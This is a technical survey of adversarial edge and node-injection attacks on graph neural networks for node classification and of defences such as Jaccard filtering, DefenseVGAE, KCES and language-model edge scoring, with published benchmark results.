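# Robust node classification on attacked graphs: Jaccard and SVD filtering compared with learned robust encoders

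## Node classification and attacks on the graph

Node classification is the task of predicting a label for every node of a graph when only a few nodes come with labels. In the standard example, a citation graph, each node is a scientific paper, each edge is a citation between two papers, and the label is the paper's topic. Each paper also has a feature vector, usually a row of zeros and ones recording which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in the paper. People label a small share of the papers by hand, and the classifier predicts the topics of the rest.

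A graph neural network (GNN) computes each node's representation from its own features and those of its neighbours. In a citation graph, this helps because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. But it also means that an attacker can change the model's prediction for a node by adding or removing a few edges, sometimes without touching the node itself. Robust node classification is the attempt to keep predictions accurate on a graph that an attacker may have altered in this way.

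### The graph convolutional network

The undefended baseline in most of this literature is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. In its usual two-layer form it is

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A}XW^{(0)}\right)W^{(1)}\right).$$

$X$ is the feature matrix, with one row per node. $A$ is the adjacency matrix, whose entry $A_{uv}$ is 1 if nodes $u$ and $v$ share an edge and 0 otherwise. Adding the identity matrix gives $\tilde{A} = A + I$, in which every node is also its own neighbour. $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees in $\tilde{A}$. The normalised adjacency matrix $\hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$ gives linked nodes $u$ and $v$ the weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u\tilde{d}_v}$. The model learns only the weight matrices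 $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns each row into probabilities, so $Z_{vc}$ is the probability that node $v$ belongs to class $c$. Training minimises the cross-entropy $-\sum_v \ln Z_{v,c_v}$ over the labelled nodes, where $c_v$ is the known label of $v$.

Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ replaces each node's features with roughly an average over the node and its neighbours. The model does this twice, so each prediction depends on everything within two steps of the node. The encoder is the part of the model that turns a node and its surroundings into a vector, from which the label is then predicted. Training uses the features and edges of all nodes, including the test nodes, but not the test nodes' labels. This is called transductive learning.

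### How two false edges change a label

A simplified classifier with no weight matrices or second layer shows the weakness. Each paper has a single score, which is positive if its words suggest "neural networks" and negative if they suggest "theory". The classifier averages the scores of a paper and its neighbours, and the sign of the average determines the paper's class. For example, a neural-networks paper might score 0.2 and have two neighbours that score 0.6 and 0.4. The attacker can link it to theory papers that score −0.8.

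| Graph | Scores in the average | Mean | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.40 | neural networks |
| One false edge | 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, −0.8 | 0.10 | neural networks |
| Two false edges | 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, −0.8, −0.8 | −0.08 | theory |
| Both true edges deleted | 0.2 | 0.20 | neural networks |

Deleting edges removes support but leaves the paper's own words, which still indicate the right class, while adding edges introduces contrary evidence. The attacker also needs more false edges when the paper has more neighbours. If the paper had had ten neighbours averaging 0.5, the attacker would have needed seven false edges instead of two.

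The same pattern appears in real attacks. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, observed that nodes with more neighbours are harder to attack. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, argue that the usual choice of target nodes (ten confidently classified, ten barely classified, twenty at random) may include too few well-connected nodes and so make attacks look stronger than they are. Their protocol adds ten nodes of the highest degree and ten of the lowest.

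### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A local attack aims at one chosen node, while a global attack aims to lower accuracy over the whole test set. Many papers call these "targeted" and "untargeted" attacks, but *DeepRobust* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020), the manual of a software library for attacks and defences, defines a targeted attack as one that forces a particular wrong label.

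Attacks also differ in timing. A poisoning attack changes the graph before training, so the model learns from false edges. An evasion attack changes the graph at prediction time, after the model has trained on the clean version. Poisoning suits the transductive setting, where training and test nodes are in the same graph from the start.

A white-box attacker knows the model, its parameters and the labels. A grey-box attacker knows the training data and labels but not the model, and so trains a substitute, called a surrogate. A black-box attacker knows neither the parameters nor the labels.

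The attacker may flip edges, flip feature entries, or add new nodes. Edges get most of the attention, with some reason, since Wu and colleagues found that changing features alone generally failed to change the target's class. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) describes NIPA, a reinforcement-learning method that adds isolated fake nodes to the graph, then links and labels them step by step.

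The budget $\Delta$ caps the total number of changes:

$$\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}| + \sum_{u}\sum_{i}|X_{ui}-X'_{ui}| \le \Delta,$$

where $A'$ and $X'$ are the altered matrices. For global attacks researchers usually state it as a percentage of the edges. Five per cent of Cora-ML, a citation graph with 7,981 edges, comes to about 400 changes. For local attacks the natural unit is the target's degree, and a budget of 100% lets the attacker change as many edges as the target has.

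An attack can stay within its budget and still be easy to notice. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, therefore also required that the altered graph pass a statistical test comparing its degree distribution with the original's, and that any word added to a paper plausibly occur alongside the words already there. Later work often drops such conditions. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, keep only the budget because they want the strongest attack they can find.

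### Poisoning as two nested problems

A poisoning attacker has to anticipate the training that will follow. Written for edge changes, the problem is

$$\max_{A'\in\Phi(A)} \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(A',X)\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\left(f_{\theta}(A',X)\right).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier with parameters $\theta$ (for a GCN, the two weight matrices), $\Phi(A)$ is the set of graphs within the budget, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the ordinary training loss, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ measures how badly the trained model performs. The inner problem is the defender's training run, which is separate for each candidate graph. Evasion has no inner problem to solve, since $\theta^*$ is fixed by training on the clean graph.

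In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) poisoned a quarter of the edges of Cora-ML, then tested weights trained on the clean graph on the poisoned one, and vice versa. Weights from clean training reached 83% accuracy on the poisoned graph, against 85% on the clean one. Weights from poisoned training reached only 52%, even on the clean graph. The attack did its damage mostly through the learned weights, so edges that work well for poisoning may do little in an evasion attack.

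Exact solutions are infeasible in either setting. An edge is either present or absent, which rules out small gradient steps, and the number of possible combinations grows very rapidly with the budget. The four attacks in common use are different approximations.

### How the main attacks choose edges

Nettack, the local attack of Zügner and colleagues, first removes the ReLU from the GCN and trains the resulting linear surrogate, $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat{A}^2XW)$, on the clean graph. For every permitted edge flip, it computes the target node's new margin, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the original class. This takes little compute because Nettack uses a formula to update $\hat{A}^2$ after a single flip. It scores feature changes in a similar way, makes the highest-scoring change of either kind, and repeats until the budget is used up. In a direct attack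 it alters the target itself, while in an influencer attack it may alter only other nodes, such as five of the target's neighbours, whose changes affect the target through the model.

Metattack, from Zügner and Günnemann, is a global poisoning attack that accounts for how changes to the graph affect training. It treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, trains a surrogate for 100 steps, and differentiates the attack loss with respect to every entry of the matrix, through all the training steps. The resulting meta-gradient estimates how each edge flip would change the loss after training. Metattack makes the best permitted flip, retrains the surrogate from scratch, and repeats. Since the attacker cannot see the test labels, the strongest version uses the surrogate's predictions in their place. Changing 5% of the edges raised the error of a GCN on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 24.5%.

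Both of those attacks choose one edge at a time and never revise a choice. Projected gradient descent (PGD) optimizes all the edges together. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave every pair of nodes a number $s$ between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability of flipping that pair. Each step updates all these numbers using the gradient of the attack loss. If their sum then exceeds the budget, a projection subtracts a constant from each number and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1, with the constant chosen so that they sum to the budget. The attacker finally draws 20 random graphs from the probabilities and keeps the most damaging one that respects the budget. Against a fixed GCN on Cora, with 5% of edges changed, PGD raised the error from 18.2% to 28.0%, while Metattack's edges raised it to 22.7%. This fits the mixing experiment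 above, since Metattack is designed for a model that will be retrained. PGD can also be used for poisoning. Mujkanovic and colleagues ran it on meta-gradients and found that this was often stronger than choosing edges one at a time, as Metattack does.

PGD's memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. Cora has 2,708 nodes and so about 3.7 million pairs, which is manageable, but a graph of 169,000 nodes has about 14 billion. Geisler and colleagues proposed projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD) to address this. It applies the same kind of gradient step and projection to a random block of node pairs, keeps the pairs that turn out to matter, and replaces the others with newly drawn ones. Memory use then depends on the size of the block instead of the size of the graph. Ngo and colleagues include PR-BCD in their benchmark partly for that reason.

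### Transfer and adaptive attacks

An attacker can use any of these attacks against a defended model in two ways. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the changes to the graph using another model, usually an undefended GCN, and then applies them to the defended one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the defence, differentiates through it or a smooth substitute for it, and searches only among changes that will get past it.

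An attack can give only an upper bound on robustness. If a model keeps 80% accuracy under some attack, its worst-case accuracy at that budget is at most 80%, and a better attack may lower that bound. A transfer attack can leave the bound very loose. For example, if a defence deletes a certain kind of edge and the attacker, unaware of this, uses the whole budget on those edges, the test shows only that the deletion works.

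Researchers disagree about how much adaptive attacks, which are built to break a particular defence, should count in judging robustness. Mujkanovic and colleagues want them to be the standard test, though they grant that a real adversary is unlikely to know everything about the model. Ngo and colleagues assume that neither the attacker nor the defender knows the other's method, and they leave adaptive attacks outside their focus, apart from a variant of PR-BCD. The first approach tests the worst case and the second a plausible opponent, and a defence can do well on the second test and badly on the first.

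### Why attacks connect unlike nodes

Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share labels and features; heterophily is the opposite tendency. Averaging over neighbours works well under homophily, and most published attacks work by reducing it. Zügner and Günnemann found that 71.4% of Metattack's changes to Cora-ML added edges between papers of different classes. Another 15.3% deleted edges within a class, 9.4% added edges within a class, and 3.9% deleted edges between classes.

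In an example from Wu and colleagues, node 200 in Cora-ML had three neighbours. Nettack could change features as well as edges, but changed only edges. It removed the link to node 1582, which shared some words with node 200, and added links to nodes 1762 and 350, which shared none. The simplest defences rely on this low overlap in words, measured by the Jaccard score.

Attacks mostly add edges because real graphs are sparse, so a paper with three citations has three edges to delete and thousands that could be added, and because an added edge tends to do more damage, for the reason shown in the toy example. The damage evidently also depends a good deal on which unlike nodes an attack connects. DICE, a baseline that adds random edges between classes and deletes random edges within them, raised GCN's error on Cora-ML only from 16.6% to 18.0% at the same 5% budget, even though it had access to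 every true label. Metattack raised the error to 24.5% without the test labels. Zügner and Günnemann could not determine what distinguished the harmful edges. They compared path lengths, degrees and edge centrality and found no clear separation, only a slight preference for distant nodes of low degree.

It would be a mistake, then, to treat "attacks connect unlike nodes" as a law. It describes what attacks do when nothing stops them.

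### The usual graphs and the MLP baseline

Most experiments use a few small graphs. In the table, the figures for Cora, PubMed and the full Citeseer graph come from Kipf and Welling. The figures for Cora-ML, Polblogs and the smaller Citeseer come from Zügner and colleagues, who keep only the largest connected component, the largest set of nodes in which every pair is joined by a path.

| Graph | Nodes are | Nodes | Edges |
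|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | papers | 2,708 | 5,429 |
| Cora-ML | papers | 2,810 | 7,981 |
| Citeseer, full | papers | 3,327 | 4,732 |
| Citeseer, largest component | papers | 2,110 | 3,757 |
| PubMed | papers | 19,717 | 44,338 |
| Polblogs | US political blogs | 1,222 | 16,714 |
| Chameleon | Wikipedia pages | about 2,300 | about 31,000 |
| Squirrel | Wikipedia pages | about 5,200 | about 198,000 |
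| ogbn-arxiv | papers | about 169,000 | about 1.2 million |

Cora and Cora-ML are different graphs, and "Citeseer" can mean either of two versions, so accuracies from different papers are often not comparable. Polblogs has links but no word features, so a defence based on word overlap cannot be used on it. Chameleon and Squirrel are heterophilous, so an edge between unlike pages is normal and does not indicate tampering. The benchmark of Ngo and colleagues includes both as a contrast to graphs whose edges mostly join similar nodes.

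Judging any defence also requires comparing it with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that classifies each node from its own features. An MLP ignores all edges, so changing them cannot affect it. With 20 labelled papers per class, Kipf and Welling measured the following accuracies on clean graphs.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.5% | 70.3% | 79.0% |
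| MLP | 55.1% | 46.5% | 71.4% |

The gap between the two rows shows how much accuracy the edges add, 26 points on Cora and under 8 on PubMed. A defended GNN that falls below the MLP on an attacked graph is no longer useful, because ignoring the edges would give better results. Zügner and Günnemann found that changing 5% of Citeseer's edges was enough to push an undefended GCN below a classifier that used features alone. They had labels for 10% of the nodes, more than Kipf and Welling used, which probably made the features-only classifier harder to beat.

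### Two families of defence

Defences against such attacks fall into two families. A preprocessing defence cleans the graph or the features by a fixed rule and then trains an ordinary GNN on the result. Jaccard filtering deletes edges between nodes with too few features in common. SVD filtering keeps only the strongest components of the adjacency or feature matrix, because false edges are expected to appear mostly in the weak ones. A learned robust encoder builds the defence into the model. It may learn new edge weights together with the classifier, limit the influence of any single neighbour when combining them, or train with an objective that rewards stable predictions when the input changes. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead classify defences by whether they improve the graph, the training or the architecture. Their scheme therefore groups methods that learn a cleaner graph with Jaccard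 filtering, while this report groups them with the learned encoders.

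## Removing edges between dissimilar nodes: Jaccard filtering and its successors

Jaccard filtering, which deletes edges between nodes with too few features in common, is the simplest preprocessing defence. Wu and colleagues proposed it in their 2019 paper describing the attack on node 200. Trying a learned defence first led them to this fixed rule.

### From learned edge weights to a fixed rule

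A poisoning attack works because the defender trains on the attacked graph without changing it. Wu and colleagues reasoned that if training could also change the edge weights, the graph might move away from the one the attacker built. To test this, they used Nettack to attack the Cora-ML node that a GCN had classified correctly with the most confidence. An ordinary GCN then assigned the node to a wrong class with confidence 0.998. When they made the attacked graph's edge weights trainable and kept the same loss function, the model assigned the node to its true class with confidence 0.912.

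In the clean graph, every neighbour of this node shared at least one word with it, so the attacker must have added every edge to a neighbour that shared none. Training had given most of those edges low weights. But trainable weights add parameters, which can make the model slower and less accurate. Wu and colleagues concluded that the defender could get much the same benefit by deleting, before training, the edges that training would have weakened.

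### The score and the rule

For two papers $u$ and $v$ with binary word features, the Jaccard score is

$$J_{uv}=\frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}}.$$

$M_{11}$ is the number of words that occur in both papers, $M_{10}$ the number that occur only in $u$, and $M_{01}$ the number that occur only in $v$. The score is the fraction of words occurring in at least one of the papers that occur in both. Words that occur in neither paper do not count. If they did, almost any two papers would look alike, since each uses only a small part of the vocabulary.

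The defender computes $J_{uv}$ for every edge, deletes the edge if the score is at or below a threshold $\tau$, and trains a GCN on the remaining graph. Filtering takes one pass over the edges and uses no labels. Each score depends on only two nodes, so a large graph is easy to filter in parallel.

Suppose the target paper contains words 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Neighbour | Its words | Shared words | Words in either paper | Score | Result at $\tau=0$ |
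|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3 | 5 | 0.6 | kept |
| False | 6, 7, 8 | 0 | 7 | 0 | deleted |
| False | 4, 6, 7, 8 | 1 | 7 | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 | kept |

A single shared word is enough to save a false edge at a threshold of 0.

### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold to 1/7 would delete the remaining false edge, but it would also delete genuine ones. Nettack removed the link between nodes 200 and 1582 because the two papers were similar, but Wu and colleagues give the pair a Jaccard score of only 0.113, so a threshold of 1/7 would have deleted the link even if Nettack had not. At a threshold of 0, the filter removes both false edges that Nettack added to node 200, because those neighbours share no words with it. The filter cannot restore the link to node 1582, because it only deletes edges.

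The example exaggerates the difficulty somewhat because its word lists are short. If two papers have 20 words each and share one, their score is 1/39, or about 0.026. A threshold of 0.03 would delete that edge and keep one that scores 0.113. The attacker would then need false neighbours that share two words with the target, which score 2/38, or about 0.053. To match the score of node 200's true edge, a false neighbour would need to share five words. A higher threshold therefore narrows the attacker's choice, but it also deletes more true edges. The best setting depends on how long the word lists are and how much genuine neighbours overlap.

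### The 2019 experiments

Wu and colleagues tested the filter at a threshold of 0 on 40 target nodes per graph, in the usual mix of confidently classified, barely classified and random nodes. They attacked each node, retrained the GCN and checked its prediction. Besides Nettack, they used three attacks that choose changes using gradients. FGSM uses the gradient of the loss, while JSMA uses that of the predicted class's score. IG-JSMA, their own variant, averages JSMA's gradient over the steps between an absent edge and a present one. The table gives the share of target nodes that the GCN classified correctly.

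| Attack | Cora-ML, no defence | Cora-ML, filtered | Citeseer, no defence | Citeseer, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 0.025 | 0.600 | 0.025 | 0.775 |
| FGSM | 0.025 | 0.625 | 0.025 | 0.825 |
| JSMA | 0 | 0.775 | 0.050 | 0.775 |
| IG-JSMA | 0 | 0.750 | 0.025 | 0.800 |

Under Nettack on Cora-ML, the filter raised the number of correctly classified nodes from 1 to 24 out of 40. The predictions were still less secure than before the attack. The average margin (the probability of the true class minus that of the most probable wrong class) was 0.693 on the clean graph, −0.839 after Nettack, and 0.242 after Nettack with the filter.

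The defence cost very little. Clean accuracy went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer, although Wu and colleagues excluded training runs that scored 75% or less on the first graph and 65% or less on the second. Filtering added 7.52 and 3.79 seconds to the run time, in Python code that they had not optimised. (Their Cora-ML has 2,708 nodes and 5,429 edges. Those are the figures for Cora, so they may have used that graph under the other name.)

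None of the four attackers took the filter into account, and all of them tended to connect papers with no words in common, which are exactly the edges that the filter deletes. The gains against these attacks therefore support a narrower conclusion than that of Wu and colleagues, who took them as a sign, to some degree, that the defence does not depend on the attack.

Jaccard filtering did less well in a later test. Zhang and Ma (2020), in *DefenseVGAE*, ran Nettack against 500 target nodes per graph, all of which a GCN had classified correctly before the attack. When Nettack changed one edge per target, filtering raised accuracy from 54.8% to 68.6% on Cora and from 28.6% to 79.8% on Citeseer. When it changed five, filtering raised accuracy only from 3.6% to 15.4% on Cora, and from 1.2% to 39.4% on Citeseer. Filtering also lowered accuracy on the unattacked Cora graph from 80.4% to 78.3%.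 When Metattack changed just 1% of Cora's edges, the filtered GCN reached 76.8%, slightly below the undefended GCN's 77.8%.

In both papers, the filter helped more against Nettack on Citeseer than on the other citation graph. Citeseer's larger vocabulary may explain this. It has 3,703 possible words, compared with 1,433 for Cora, so two unrelated Citeseer papers are probably more likely to share no words.

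### What the filter assumes

Li and colleagues trace the method to the observations that attackers prefer adding edges to deleting edges or editing features, and that they tend to connect dissimilar nodes. The method therefore depends on three assumptions about the attacker, as well as two about the data.

The filter assumes that the attacker mostly adds edges. About four fifths of Metattack's changes to Cora-ML were additions, so the assumption fits that attack fairly well. The filter doesn't help against an attacker who deletes edges, and any true edges it removes add to the damage. In the toy classifier of the previous section, losing both true edges did not change the prediction because the paper's own words were clear enough, but it could for a paper with less distinctive words.

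Jaccard filtering also assumes that the false neighbours have different features from the target. But the attacker only needs a neighbour from a different class, and papers from different classes can easily share a word. An attacker who knows the threshold can consider only pairs that score above it, as adaptive attacks on the filter do.

Jaccard filtering also relies on the attacker leaving features unchanged. In the example, adding word 4 to the false neighbour with words 6, 7 and 8 raises its score from 0 to 1/7. This uses one extra change from the attacker's budget for each false edge. If the attacker instead adds word 6 to the target paper, every false neighbour that contains word 6 gets past a threshold of 0, so one feature change can protect several false edges. Nettack edited no features in the attack on node 200, but no filter was in place.

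Jaccard filtering needs features that carry information about the classes. Polblogs has no features, and the usual substitute is an identity matrix, which gives each blog a single 1 in its own column. No two blogs then share a feature, so every edge scores $0/(1+1+0)=0$, and a filter with a threshold of 0 deletes every edge. The GCN is left with a different arbitrary feature for each node and can't generalize from the labelled blogs to the others. Wu and colleagues tested their attack on Polblogs but their defence only on the two citation graphs.

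Jaccard filtering also requires a homophilous graph. On heterophilous graphs such as Chameleon and Squirrel, it removes legitimate edges. GNNGuard, a learned encoder, also relies on feature similarity, but it recomputes the similarity from the node representations in every layer during training.

### Fake nodes with ordinary words

In a citation graph, an attacker who cannot edit other people's papers may still be able to add new ones. *GANI* (Fang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) presents a global poisoning attack of this kind, in which the attacker injects fake nodes and chooses their features and links.

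GANI picks a class at random for the fake node and gives the node the words that occur most often in that class, up to the average number of words in a real paper. It copies the node's number of links from a randomly chosen real node, capped at twice the average degree. To choose the links, GANI excludes real nodes in the chosen class and runs a genetic algorithm on the rest. The algorithm starts with random sets of links, combines and alters them, and keeps the sets that make a linear surrogate misclassify the most nodes. It breaks ties by keeping the set that reduces homophily more.

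Fang and colleagues added fake nodes equal to 5% of the real ones and compared a plain GCN with a filtered one.

| Graph | GCN, clean | GCN, attacked | Filtered GCN, clean | Filtered GCN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.60% | 77.25% | 83.55% | 78.35% |
| Citeseer | 72.87% | 70.27% | 72.94% | 70.53% |
| Cora-ML | 85.36% | 80.82% | 85.39% | 80.94% |
| PubMed | 86.49% | 83.92% | 86.52% | 84.06% |

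The filter reduced the loss on Cora from 6.35 points to 5.20 but made almost no difference on the other three graphs, probably because a node made of a class's most common words will share at least one of them with many papers, including papers from other classes. GANI was not an adaptive attack on the filter, as its surrogate had no defence and its features were meant to look normal.

The links caused more of the damage than the features, though. When Fang and colleagues chose the fake nodes' links with the genetic algorithm but gave the nodes random features, the plain GCN's accuracy on Cora still fell to 79.46%. With GANI's features and random links, it stayed at 83.00%. Realistic features mostly help the harmful links get past a defence.

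GANI gives all fake nodes of the same assigned class identical features. Comparing linked nodes cannot detect this, but a search for duplicates might. Fang and colleagues ran an outlier detector that examines both links and features, and none of the fake nodes were among its top-ranked outliers. They note that the attacker could add some randomness to the features, which would make duplicates harder to find.

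### Cosine similarity

The Jaccard score needs features that are either present or absent. For continuous features, such as word weights, the usual replacement is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(x_u,x_v)=\frac{x_u^\top x_v}{\lVert x_u\rVert\,\lVert x_v\rVert},$$

which measures how closely two feature vectors point in the same direction. Fang and colleagues used it in the filter on Cora-ML and PubMed. It requires no training. With binary features it is zero exactly when the Jaccard score is zero, so at a threshold of 0 the two filters delete the same edges. In the example above, the true neighbour scores 0.75 and the false neighbour with one shared word scores 0.25.

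This also assumes that direction in feature space reflects what the nodes are about. The threshold becomes harder to choose when most entries of the vectors are nonzero, as in language model output, because hardly any pair scores exactly zero. The defender then has to find a positive cutoff that separates true edges from false ones.

### Rebuilding the graph

Zhang and Ma's DefenseVGAE predicts which edges should exist instead of comparing raw features. It uses a variational graph autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each node into a short code and then reconstructs the graph from the codes.

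A two-layer GCN reads the attacked graph and produces a mean and a variance for each of 16 numbers per node. Drawing from these distributions gives the node's code $z_u$. The model then estimates the probability of an edge between $u$ and $v$ as

$$p_{uv}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_u^\top z_v}},$$

which is high when the two codes point the same way. Training raises this probability for pairs that are linked in the attacked graph and lowers it for the others, with extra weight on linked pairs because there are so few of them. A penalty keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. Finally, Zhang and Ma rank all pairs by probability, keep a fixed percentage from the top as edges of a new graph, and train an ordinary GCN on it.

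DefenseVGAE is designed to keep more edges than the attacked graph had, because well-connected nodes are harder to attack. In the tests against Nettack, it kept 20 times as many. It can therefore restore an edge that the attacker deleted, which no Jaccard filter can do. It also works on Polblogs, because its codes can reflect the pattern of links when there are no useful features.

The defender now trains an autoencoder, without labels and separately from the classifier. The new assumption is that a code of 16 numbers per node can capture the general pattern of the graph but not the individual false edges. This is plausible when false edges are rare. But the GCN that produces the codes also averages over false neighbours, so a target node with many of them gets a distorted code.

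On Cora, DefenseVGAE correctly classified 81.8% of the target nodes when Nettack changed one edge per target, compared with 68.6% for Jaccard filtering. With five edges changed per target, the figures fell to 19.0% and 15.4%. On Citeseer, DefenseVGAE did worse than Jaccard filtering in both cases, with 66.0% against 79.8% for one edge and 20.6% against 39.4% for five. The order reversed on both graphs when Metattack changed 5% of the edges. DefenseVGAE then reached 67.8% on Cora, against 71.6% for Jaccard filtering, and 64.6% on Citeseer, against 62.1%. Its clearest success was on Polblogs, where it reached 93.25% under the same attack, compared with 77.20% for an undefended GCN.

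### Scoring edges by their effect on the whole graph

Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, score each edge by how removing it changes a property of the graph. Their method, KCES, takes this property from a theoretical bound on the test error of a very wide two-layer network.

KCES begins by averaging each node's features with those of its neighbours, as a GCN does, and scaling the result to length 1. The result for node $i$ is $\tilde{x}_i$. The similarity of two nodes is then

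$$H_{ij}=\frac{\tilde{x}_i^\top\tilde{x}_j\left(\pi-\arccos(\tilde{x}_i^\top\tilde{x}_j)\right)}{2\pi},$$

which is 1/2 for identical nodes and 0 for nodes with nothing in common. Next, the method needs labels for all nodes. Since most true labels are unknown, it runs K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on the averaged features and uses the cluster assignments, coded as numbers, as pseudo-labels $\hat{y}$. The graph kernel complexity of a graph with $N$ nodes is

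$$\mathrm{GKC}=\frac{2\,\hat{y}^\top H^{-1}\hat{y}}{N}.$$

The complexity is low when similar nodes have similar labels. For two nodes with similarity 0.3, it is $2/(0.5+0.3)=2.5$ if both have the label 1, and $2/(0.5-0.3)=10$ if one has the label 1 and the other −1. A false edge between nodes of different classes makes them more similar after averaging, which tends to raise the complexity.

An edge's KC score is the absolute change in GKC from deleting only that edge. KCES removes the edges with the highest scores, and Jia and colleagues choose the fraction to remove, between 10% and 90%, by validation accuracy.

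They describe the method as training-free. That is true of the scores, which require clustering but no neural network. However, choosing the fraction requires training a classifier for each candidate value and testing it on labelled nodes.

The theory also gives limited support for deleting high-scoring edges. Because the score is an absolute value, an edge whose removal would greatly increase the complexity scores as high as one whose removal would reduce it by the same amount. A very useful edge can therefore be among the first deleted. The error after deleting an edge is bounded by $\sqrt{\mathrm{GKC}}+\sqrt{\mathrm{KC}}$ plus a small term, so a higher score makes the guarantee weaker. The bound also uses the true labels instead of the clusters.

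The case for KCES is therefore empirical, and its new assumption is that the most influential edges in an attacked graph are mostly the attacker's. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that high-scoring edges need not be harmful on a clean graph. On Cora and PubMed, they found that Metattack shifted the scores upwards, and that accuracy was highest after deleting high-scoring edges, lower after deleting random ones, and lowest after deleting low-scoring ones. The clustering seems to matter little. When Metattack changed 25% of Cora's edges, accuracy stayed between 79.9% and 81.3% as the number of clusters varied from 2 to 30.

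KCES works on Polblogs, where Jia and colleagues mark Jaccard filtering as inapplicable. With identity features, averaging over neighbours makes each node's features show which nodes it links to, so blogs that share many neighbours count as similar. KCES also had higher accuracy than Jaccard filtering in most of the tests by Jia and colleagues against attacks not designed for either method.

Computing the scores exactly would mean inverting a matrix for every edge, so Jia and colleagues instead use a small part of the graph around each edge and update earlier results. On PubMed, their filtering and 200 rounds of training together took 6.40 seconds, compared with 3.46 for Jaccard filtering and 2.30 for an undefended GCN.

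### Language models as judges of edges

All of these methods reduce a paper to a list of words or a vector of numbers. Papers on the same topic can use different vocabularies, and those on different topics can share common words. A large language model can compare the texts themselves.

In *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) first tested whether better node features would be enough to protect GNNs from attack. They gave GNNs features from several language models and used Metattack to change 20% of the edges in Cora and PubMed. Accuracy still fell by 23.1% on average, compared with 35.5% for a GCN with ordinary word features. They therefore built LLM4RGNN, a system that uses language models to repair the graph.

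Zhang and colleagues started with GPT-4, a large model from OpenAI. Given the texts of two nodes, GPT-4 writes a short analysis and rates from 1 to 6 how relevant they are to each other. Asking it about every possible pair of nodes in PubMed would have cost about \$9.72 million, so the researchers used its answers to train a smaller model. To build the training data, they attacked a clean citation graph with Metattack, Nettack and a third method, then asked GPT-4 about the edges that the attacks had added or removed, along with some untouched ones. They kept an answer only if it rated an added edge 1 to 3 or a genuine edge 4 to 6. They then used the scores and analyses for the remaining 26,518 edges to train an open model such as Mistral-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters.

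The smaller model scores every edge of a newly attacked graph, and LLM4RGNN deletes those that score at or below a threshold. Scoring all the missing edges would take too long even with this model, so Zhang and colleagues train a small neural network on text vectors, using the model's scores as labels. For each node, this network proposes a limited number of new neighbours with high predicted relevance, so LLM4RGNN can restore true edges that the attacker deleted.

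When Metattack changed 10% of PubMed's edges, a GCN's accuracy was 67.5% on the attacked graph and 85.0% after LLM4RGNN repaired it, close to its clean accuracy of 85.6%. LLM4RGNN also helped against DICE, an attack that was not used to create its training examples, raising accuracy from 74.5% to 84.9% when 40% of PubMed's edges were changed. On ogbn-arxiv, accuracy after repair was slightly higher when Metattack had changed 20% of the edges (69.2%) than when the graph was clean (68.2%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the false edges were useful negative examples for the network that predicts missing edges.

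They also considered an attacker who has access to the trained Mistral model and adds only edges that the model scores 4 or higher. With 10% of PubMed's edges changed in this way, an undefended GCN reached 81.5% and the repaired version 84.8%. The undefended result is 14 points higher than under Metattack at the same budget, so edges between papers that look related did much less harm. But this attacker left the texts unchanged.

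Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, describe a method that needs less computation. It uses a language model to convert each node's text into a vector, instead of to write a judgement, and deletes edges whose endpoints have low cosine similarity. The filter itself needs no training, though the model that produces the vectors may. The table shows the accuracy of a GCN with vectors from TAPE, which trains a small language model on the papers' texts and explanations written by GPT-3.5.

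| Graph | Clean | After Metattack | After Metattack, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.7% | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| PubMed | 93.1% | 84.9% | 94.2% |
| ogbn-products | 85.9% | 84.3% | 86.3% |
| Tape-arxiv23 | 74.5% | 71.3% | 74.9% |

The gain is more than nine points on PubMed and zero on Cora. On the other three graphs, accuracy is higher after filtering than on the clean graph, which suggests that the filter also removes genuine edges between papers on different topics. Ma and colleagues add that the result depends on the threshold and that graphs with stronger homophily typically need a lower one.

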